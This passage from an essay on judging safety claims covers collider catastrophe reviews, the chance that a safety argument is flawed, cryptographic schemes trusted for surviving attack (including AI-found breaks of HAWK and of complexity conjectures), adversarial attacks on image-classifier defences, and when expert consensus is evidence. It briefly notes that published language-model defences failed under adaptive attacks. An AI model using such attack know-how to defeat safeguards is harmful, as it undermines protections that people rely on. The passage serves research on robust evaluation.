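- Strangelets: ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A lump that also contains many strange quarks, a strangelet, might be more stable than a nucleus. If it had a negative charge, it could attract nuclei and convert them one after another until the whole planet was strange matter.

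*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, deals briefly with black holes. Even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10^22 times too weak to form one.

For vacuum decay, the reviewers relied on cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space and collide with one another and with other matter. About 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If none of the natural collisions had triggered a decay, the chance that RHIC would do so was below about 2 × 10^11 / 10^47, or 2 × 10^-36. For gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays, the bound was 2 × 10^-26. This is essentially the reasoning behind the rule of three, applied to collisions that have already occurred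 in nature.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 per year. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had by then been running for five years with this gap in its safety argument.

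Strangelets were the hardest case. Four things would have to be true for them to be dangerous: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to matter, the stable form has a negative charge, and a collision can make such a lump. Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each one and knew of no plausible way for the third or fourth to be true. They also used evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei had struck iron on its surface about 10^28 times, at energies comparable to those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without turning the Moon into strange matter.

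### What the first reviews got wrong

The Moon is an imperfect stand-in for a collider. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the products fly onward at high speed, and a strangelet among them might break up before it could stop. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a strangelet almost at rest.

A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in space, which can also produce slow strangelets. New stars would sweep these up and then explode like supernovae. From the rarity of supernovae, the group calculated that ten years of running RHIC had less than a 2 × 10^-8 chance of destroying the Earth quickly. This bound also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second might do harm in a collider but decay in space before it reached a star.

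Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, discussed such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). He noted that the gaps did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. His later paper was about how much risk the physicists seemed willing to accept.

In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven group wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would use that figure to reassure the public about the destruction of the Earth. The supernova group had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at the upper limit of their own bound, one catastrophe would be expected in that time.

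Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A chance of 2 × 10^-8 gives 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven group's weakest revised bound, 10^-5, gives 60,000. He also compared the bounds with a British standard for nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. The world has roughly a billion times as many people, so a consistent limit for killing everyone would be about 10^-15 per year, and lower if future generations are counted.

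Regulators need some way to compare small chances of large losses, and Kent's method of multiplying the probability by the world's population is a standard one. Álvaro de Rújula, who helped derive the supernova bound, called it "absurd". A better objection is that these figures were upper bounds. Nobody expected RHIC to kill 120 people, and Kent agreed that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. The calculation shows only that the supernova evidence could not establish by itself that RHIC was acceptably safe.

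After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group still concluded that RHIC was safe, but it dropped one of its arguments and relied on theory. It also removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. But he understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

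### The second round, at CERN

The black hole argument also had to be revised. In some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at tiny distances. If one of these theories was right, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building near Geneva, might produce microscopic black holes after all.

Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, reported a broad consensus that this radiation exists, but no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect it directly. The reviewers, four of whom were theorists at CERN, also asked what would happen if the consensus was wrong, rather than rest the case for the LHC's safety on agreement about an untested prediction.

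More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete runs of the LHC's experiments. If those collisions made stable black holes with an electric charge, the Earth would have stopped them, so its survival is evidence that they are not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about neutral black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the planet, while one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

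The reviewers therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. In some versions of the theory, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left. If it grew fast enough to be dangerous, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs known to be billions of years old.

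The neutron-star evidence is weaker because two unlikely possibilities, if both true, could explain why the stars survive. The most energetic cosmic rays might be mainly heavy nuclei, and high-energy neutrinos might be absent or interact too weakly to make black holes. Giddings and Mangano did not need this evidence because the white-dwarf evidence excluded the same black-hole scenarios.

CERN's 2003 review had also found no conceivable threat. An outsider comparing only the conclusions would have seen no change by 2008, although the case for safety had become considerably stronger.

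### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case the report describes. The second is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does.

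Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

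The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate. An engineer who finds a mistake in the calculations for a footbridge can fall back on how often similar bridges collapse, but a new kind of experiment has no such record. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a gap in the Moon argument would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely, which in effect argues that the number is tiny. That is fair, but it relies on the theoretical arguments, which could also be flawed.

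The chance of a flaw is a little easier to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists checking whether an experiment might destroy the Earth are probably more careful than the average author, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova bound took about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the annual risk the calculation allowed.

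An extremely small probability calculated from a safety argument is a poor guide to the actual risk, because the argument may be flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote both 2008 papers on the LHC, spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that the collider would cause a black hole disaster. If the argument had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a billion chance of disaster, the overall risk would be 10^-15, which is far higher than 10^-40.

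This reasoning doesn't forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Their argument works for pencils because nobody can name a mechanism by which dropping one would cause a catastrophe. Physicists could name such a mechanism for strangelets, so that case needed a separate safety argument.

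### When several arguments are better than one

Additional arguments can reduce the chance that an undetected flaw matters. If three arguments are each enough to establish safety, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion.

If all three also depend on one assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 10,000. A fourth argument with the same assumption would hardly reduce it. This is the common-cause problem of the reactor studies, where one flood could disable both the grid connection and the backup generators.

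Arguments based on different data are still not independent if finding a flaw in one would give reason to doubt the others. Kent warned that the theoretical case for RHIC's safety and the bounds from cosmic rays were linked, because calculating the bounds also required theory about how strangelets form and move.

The LHC arguments were partly linked as well. A dangerous black hole would have to be stable and electrically neutral. But as Ellis and colleagues acknowledged, the process that would normally neutralise a black hole relies on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If Hawking radiation did not exist, black holes would probably keep their charge, and the Earth's survival would be good evidence against them. The danger would remain only if physicists were wrong about Hawking radiation in a way that still let black holes lose their charge.

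The white-dwarf argument adds more, because it assumes that both of these protections have failed and uses the ages of stars instead. It still needs a model of how black holes form, slow down and grow, so an error about gravity could affect it too. Ord and colleagues thought the combined case was much stronger than any of its parts, but they did not think it should be the final word on the LHC. They recommended that others repeat the calculations independently. They also recommended that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" assess the risk, and that each team then criticise the other's work.

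## Cryptography and machine-learning defences: trust from surviving attack

Ord and colleagues wanted a red team to try to show that a collider was dangerous. Cryptographers have worked this way for decades. They publish a new scheme, invite anyone to try to break it, and trust it more the longer it survives. Some schemes have lasted 25 years, but in 2026 AI systems overturned several claims that had withstood years of expert attack.

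### Why cryptographers publish their schemes

Encryption turns a message into something that only the holder of a key can read, and a digital signature lets a reader check who wrote it. The safety claim for both is about how much work an attacker would have to do without the key. For example, breaking a scheme with 128-bit security should take about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could carry out.

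Ordinary use can't test such a claim. A weak cipher scrambles and unscrambles messages as smoothly as a strong one, so a billion messages sent without trouble are almost no evidence of its strength. The rule of three doesn't help either, because an attacker will look for the one case that the trials missed.

Designers are also poor judges of their own work. The security expert Bruce Schneier has long pointed out that anyone can invent a cipher that they cannot break themselves. Cryptographers therefore publish everything about a scheme except the keys, so that rivals can attack it. A successful break makes a researcher's reputation and is often easy to verify. For example, a rival who works out a secret key from public information has shown that the scheme is broken, whatever its designers think. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to the shuttle's O-rings, and he had no comparable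 way to demonstrate it.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a scheme should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. A cipher that nobody has studied would also have no known attacks. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

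### What a security proof leaves open

Many modern schemes also come with a security proof, which shows how to turn any fast way of breaking the scheme into a fast way of solving a well-known mathematical problem. If the problem has no fast solution, nobody can break the scheme quickly.

Such a proof rules out shortcuts that avoid the problem and lets researchers concentrate on one clearly stated problem instead of hundreds of separate schemes. But the guarantee holds only if the problem is hard, and nobody has proved that any problem used in practical public-key encryption is hard. Proving it would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

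The proof also covers only the attackers it describes. Someone who can measure how long a chip takes to decrypt a message may learn more than the proof allowed for. And programmers can make mistakes when they turn a sound design into code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found flaws in the algorithms themselves.

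Cryptographers believe that the mathematical problems underlying their schemes are hard mainly because nobody has found a fast way to solve them. A security proof shows that breaking a scheme would require solving such a problem, so trust in the scheme can be based on how long the problem has withstood attack, which is usually longer than the scheme has.

### Three candidates that fell late

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for post-quantum cryptographic schemes, which are meant to resist attacks by both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. It accepted 69 candidates and opened them to public attack over several rounds.

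Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, became one of NIST's last three signature finalists. In February 2022, Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. The attack recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours at Rainbow's lowest security level. NIST did not select the scheme.

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys, used a design from 2011. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a reduced version. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round on 5 July 2022, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it before the end of the month. They recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack drew on a theorem from 1997, and David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, said somebody could have noticed it at any time.

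NIST called for more signature schemes in 2022. One candidate was HAWK, which Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes as an experimental system. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

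HAWK's designers expected an attack on its smallest version, HAWK-256, to take about 2^64 steps. The new attack took about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At that speed, 2^64 steps would have taken about 28,000 years.

HAWK-256 was only a challenge version, and larger keys remain impractical to attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition, according to the French report *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*.

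| Scheme | Time survived | Effort of the break | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 17 years | 53 hours on a laptop to recover a key at the lowest security level | Never a NIST standard |
| SIKE | 11 years | About an hour on one core to recover a key for the smallest version | Trials only |
| HAWK | Two years of official review | 60 hours and about $100,000 to find; under four hours on a server to recover a key for the challenge version | None |

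The times for Rainbow and SIKE are the running times of the finished attacks. Finding the attacks took much longer, and nobody recorded how many failed attempts came first. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in web connections in 2019, but they combined it with older encryption, so an attacker would have had to break both.

### A conjecture that nobody had refuted

Theoretical computer scientists also rely on unproven claims that have survived attempts to refute them. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT.

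The 3-SAT problem is like planning a party with n possible guests and a long list of conditions, each mentioning three guests, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". The task is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every condition. Trying every list takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially with n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. Their hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

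Other researchers showed that if the hypothesis is true, many more problems are hard. For example, finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people would also take exponential time. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, called this kind of conjecture reasonable because more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on trying every possible solution.

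The computer scientist Bill Gasarch gave reasons for the belief in notes from about 2024, which appear in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm, which Gasarch thought worth noting but did not count as mathematical evidence. Beyond that, it was "just my opinion". Lance Fortnow, who writes the same blog, said in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in several strong assumptions of this type, including a stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

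In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a proof that a computer had checked. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a power that is at most a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. This refutes the hypothesis, but the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.97 for a million guests and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 guests.

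The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the standard software for such problems. P versus NP is still open, and the results that researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true, although the hypothesis no longer supports them.

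Two other widely held conjectures were disproved in the same month. One was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992, which for a billion numbers saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The other concerned the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. Treating any of the three conjectures as an established theorem would have been a mistake, though using them to decide which programs to write would have done no harm.

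### Years without a break measure the attackers

How much a scheme's survival should raise confidence in it depends on how likely its attackers were to find a flaw if it had one. Suppose half of all new schemes have a serious flaw. If two years of review would expose such a flaw 80% of the time, a scheme that survives has a 1 in 6 chance of still having one. If review would expose it only 40% of the time, the chance is 3 in 8, so the same two-year record is much weaker evidence. The smallpox commissions faced the same issue when they asked whether a country's searches would have found a case if there had been one.

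SIKE survived for 11 years partly because few people who studied it knew the relevant theorem. HAWK's reviewers knew more about where to look, because earlier researchers had identified a mathematical property that would allow a faster attack if someone could find it. Two years of review did not establish whether anyone could, but an AI model settled the question in less than three days.

A reputation for strength depends on attempts to break the system, but it can also discourage them. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, a standard cipher, Claude replied that there was nothing easy to find because AES was so well studied. It made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas. In the HAWK project, one of two AI agents dismissed the key idea as infeasible before the other made it work. Human researchers presumably abandon ideas for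 similar reasons, though they seldom record doing so.

Several claims may also have survived for the same reason. Gasarch believed the three conjectures on nearly identical grounds, and a new type of attacker then refuted all three within a month. If human researchers share training and favourite techniques, they will tend to miss the same things, so their failure to refute three conjectures is much weaker evidence than three independent failures would be.

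### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK were broken before anybody depended on them alone. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Both made the discovery during tests of models they had not released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and, according to the statement, "have always existed". The affected schemes therefore had these flaws the whole time they were withstanding attack.

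The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Both are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Only a small group can examine the direct evidence, so everyone else has to rely on agreement among experts. The software developer Michael Tsai collects the other reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA) referred to the discoveries on 2 December and told operators of national security systems to speed up the change. British officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare,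 said after a briefing that people should assume the warning applied to anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two older families of schemes. His advice tells people what to replace, but not which algorithms have weaknesses or how serious those weaknesses are.

The agreement is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because companies and governments would be unlikely to rush into an expensive change otherwise. It is weaker evidence that there is no immediate threat. As with NASA's risk figure for the shuttle, officials might have said the same thing even if the threat were immediate, in this case to avoid a panic.

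Replacing a broken encryption scheme also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

### What has held

AES, the cipher Claude was reluctant to attack, has been a US standard since 2001, and few encryption algorithms have received more scrutiny. The version Anthropic studied scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers test it by attacking weaker versions with fewer rounds. Claude sped up the best known attack of one type on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack does not break the full cipher, and even against seven rounds it is completely impractical, because the attacker would need to get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted.

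Attacks on weakened versions of a cipher show how much safety margin the full version has left. If the best attack advances from breaking five rounds to breaking seven, the cipher is losing margin, even if nobody has read a protected message. Cryptographers publish each advance as evidence against the cipher, whereas NASA's managers explained away the eroded O-rings.

NIST's main post-quantum standards have also survived a recent test. They use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and in November 2026 Anthropic shared new results about them with cryptographers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by specialists in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes one result, a new quantum attack on lattices with extra structure, the kind that the standards use. Against the standards themselves, the attack would take far more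 than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it much worse than earlier attacks that were already infeasible. It matters because security would grow more slowly than cryptographers had believed if they scaled up the standards in a certain way. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon.

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that weakening a mathematical assumption is not the same as breaking a scheme. Whether a scheme is broken depends on how much work the improved attack still requires, so each scheme has to be checked separately.

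Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the schemes without that structure are secure. So AI can add to a scheme's record of surviving attack as well as end it. Suppose human researchers have spent 250 working years attacking a scheme without breaking it, and an AI system then does as much useful work in a month and also fails. That month adds as much support for the scheme as all the earlier work did.

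A failed attack supports trust in a scheme only if someone reports it. If laboratories announce only the schemes they break, outsiders can't distinguish a scheme that resisted a serious attack from one that nobody tried to break. CIRG therefore asked AI laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

Anthropic describes the HAWK result as cryptography research working as intended, since NIST's review is meant to find weaknesses before deployment. The process kept all three broken candidates out of the standards. But Rainbow was still a finalist five months before NIST announced its first selections, so a slower attacker might have been too late. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 had escaped review both before and after deployment.

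Cryptographers plan for such failures. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems that let operators quickly replace one scheme with another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise concludes that readiness depends on being able to switch algorithms rather than on trusting a single one. An organisation that follows this advice can use a scheme without being certain it will last.

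### Defences for image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have also published defences and invited trust in them, but with much less outside testing. An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. In 2013 researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. Many groups then proposed defences, usually reporting their own tests that showed the defences worked.

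In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. They defeated six completely and one partially before the conference took place. The other two largely held up. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 of the later defences they examined.

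Tramèr and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate how to test defences, so the second result doesn't mean that every defence of the period failed. The first result came from a fairer sample, which consisted of the defences presented at one conference that made a particular type of claim and had no mathematical guarantee. For those defences, acceptance by expert reviewers was poor evidence that a defence worked. The reviewers had judged a written account of the tests, and most had probably never tried to break the defence.

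Defences with a mathematical guarantee are closer to a cipher with a security proof. They can prove that no change to a picture below a stated size will alter its label, but they don't cover larger changes or other ways of altering the picture.

A new cipher also faces attackers who did not design it, and its users can wait years before relying on it. The classifier defences had mostly faced attacks only from their inventors, over the few months it takes to write a paper. Researchers have since found that many published defences for language models also failed once somebody designed an attack specifically against them.

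Athalye and colleagues asked the inventors of defences to state exactly what an attacker may know and do, to make claims specific enough for others to test, and to release their code and trained models. Above all, evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and will adapt to it, as cryptographers do when they publish everything except the key.

Most of the 13 defences in the later study had already undergone some testing of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues found that the attacks had been too weak, and warned that no standard set would be enough to test every defence. They asked evaluators to work out why a defence might fail, design an attack for that weakness, and keep revising the attack if it didn't work.

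## When agreement among experts is evidence

An outsider would have seen experts agree both when reviewers accepted new defences for image classifiers and when commissions certified the end of smallpox. Only the commissions' agreement was a good reason to trust the claim, because they would have been much less likely to agree if it had been false.

### Majorities of independent judges

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem about groups that vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members' mistakes are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin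 that is biased towards the truth.

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. A large group therefore helps only if its members are better than chance on the particular question.

But Condorcet's judges would almost never reach a consensus. On average, about 61 of the 101 would give the right answer, and the chance that 96 or more would is less than one in a trillion. When nearly all the experts in a real field agree, either each of them is far more than 60% likely to be right on that question, or something they share has led them towards the same answer.

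### Shared mistakes

Judges who vote in secret can't influence one another's votes, but they may still make the same mistakes because they saw the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. If one of them is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose all 101 judges rely on one laboratory report, which is misleading in one case out of ten. Each judge is right 65% of the time when the report is sound and 15% of the time when it is misleading, which still averages 60%. The majority is almost always right when the report is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 90% of the time overall. Adding a million judges would not raise that figure noticeably.

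Treating sound and misleading reports separately doesn't rescue Condorcet's theorem. It makes the judges' remaining mistakes independent, but the theorem also requires the judges to be right more often than not, and they aren't when the report misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and calls the infallibility of huge groups untenable. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with more defensible assumptions, in which large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong.

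For experts who estimate a number, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much the overlap costs. Let n experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance v, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent experts would have an error variance of v/m. The two averages are equally accurate when

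m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand experts are worth about ten independent ones. The table shows how many independent experts a group is worth at different correlations.

| Experts in the group | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

A group of experts whose errors have a correlation of r never provides more evidence than 1/r independent experts, however large it gets. New members help much more if they make different mistakes. Ten experts from one school of thought, with a correlation of 0.4, provide as much evidence as 2.2 independent experts, and ten more from the same school raise this only to 2.3. Ten from a second school, whose errors are uncorrelated with the first school's, would raise it to 4.3.

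The formula applies to numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no votes, and it assumes the same correlation between every pair of experts. It also requires the correlation between the experts' errors, which is hard to measure. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects studies in which experts' estimates had correlations of 0.6 to 0.97, in subjects from magazine advertising to medicine. These figures probably overstate how much of their error the experts shared, because two forecasters who were always right would also have a correlation of 1.

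Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 expert panels that had answered questions with known answers. Cooke looked at where each true answer fell within each expert's stated range of probabilities, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. As a rough guide, a panel with that correlation would be worth fewer than three independent experts, whatever its size.

Agreement within these panels did not predict how well they did. Panels whose experts erred in different directions tended to be better calibrated, while panels whose experts erred in the same direction tended to have smaller percentage errors in their average estimates. Neither relationship was strong. Cooke recommends looking for better experts rather than bigger crowds, which is good advice when a few dozen people are estimating numbers they are unsure about. It applies less to a claim that thousands of researchers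 have tested for decades, such as that smoking causes cancer, because the panels' estimates had no such history of testing.

### Agreement that would have arisen anyway

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a safety problem is solved, given that experts agree it is. The calculation needs three numbers: how probable it was that the problem was solved before taking the agreement into account, how probable the agreement is if the problem is solved, and how probable the agreement is if it isn't.

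Suppose an outsider gives the claim a 20% chance before hearing from the experts, and thinks they would agree 90% of the time if the problem really were solved. Suppose also that fashion, shared data or pressure would lead them to agree 30% of the time even if it weren't. Once the outsider learns that they agree, the probability that the problem is solved is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

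If they would agree on a false claim only 3% of the time, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 0.18 / 0.204 ≈ 88%

The experts could be equally numerous, sincere and confident in both versions. Their number isn't part of the calculation, and matters only if a larger group is harder to mislead.

Real cases can reach figures like 3%. In the earlier smallpox example, two years of searching would have missed a surviving chain of infection about 2.5% of the time. At the other extreme, if an organisation would announce the same thing 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the announcement leaves the outsider's estimate at 20%. NASA's official risk figure for the shuttle is close to this extreme.

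A lack of agreement is evidence too. On the same assumptions, an outsider who learns that the experts do not agree should lower the probability that the problem is solved from 20% to about 3%. This holds only if the experts have had time to agree. In a young field, they might be divided for years about a problem that somebody has already solved.

Whether 88% is high enough depends on what happens if the claim is false. Miller, in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, discusses the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that people should demand more evidence when an error would do more damage. Suppose acting on a false claim would do 99 times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good. Then nobody should act on the claim unless it is at least 99% likely to be true. Expert agreement could raise the probability from 20% to 99% only if the chance of experts agreeing that an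 unsolved problem was solved were about 0.2% or less. I doubt anyone could show this about a whole field.

Experts' attitudes to risk can also shape their judgements. Douglas describes four studies of the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. The studies classified some slides differently and so reached different results about whether dioxin causes cancer. Douglas argues that a society worried mainly about cancer should count borderline slides as diseased, and one worried mainly about overregulation should count them as healthy. If all the experts on a panel share the same attitude to risk, they may agree on borderline cases for that reason alone.

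### Miller's three conditions

An outsider can't look up the chance that a field would agree on a false claim, and can only ask how the agreement might have come about and check for signs of each explanation. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that a consensus supports a claim when shared knowledge is the best explanation for the consensus. The rival explanations are luck, circumstances that mislead everyone, and a decision to agree for other reasons.

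Beatty's example of such a decision is a 1956 report on atomic radiation, in which leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject and thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

Miller sets three conditions for ruling out the rival explanations:

- Shared standards: the people who agree use the same standards of evidence, the same formalism and the same basic picture of what the world contains.
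- Several lines of evidence: different kinds of evidence support the claim and all seem to agree with one another.
- Social diversity: the people who agree have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

Each condition is a matter of degree. A consensus that falls short may still be correct, and the evidence behind it may still be good, but the agreement adds nothing to that evidence.

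The condition about shared standards excludes cases where people agree only on wording. Miller's example is the final document of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings. People do not have to agree about everything, however. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality but use the same equations, so Miller limits the consensus to what those equations predict.

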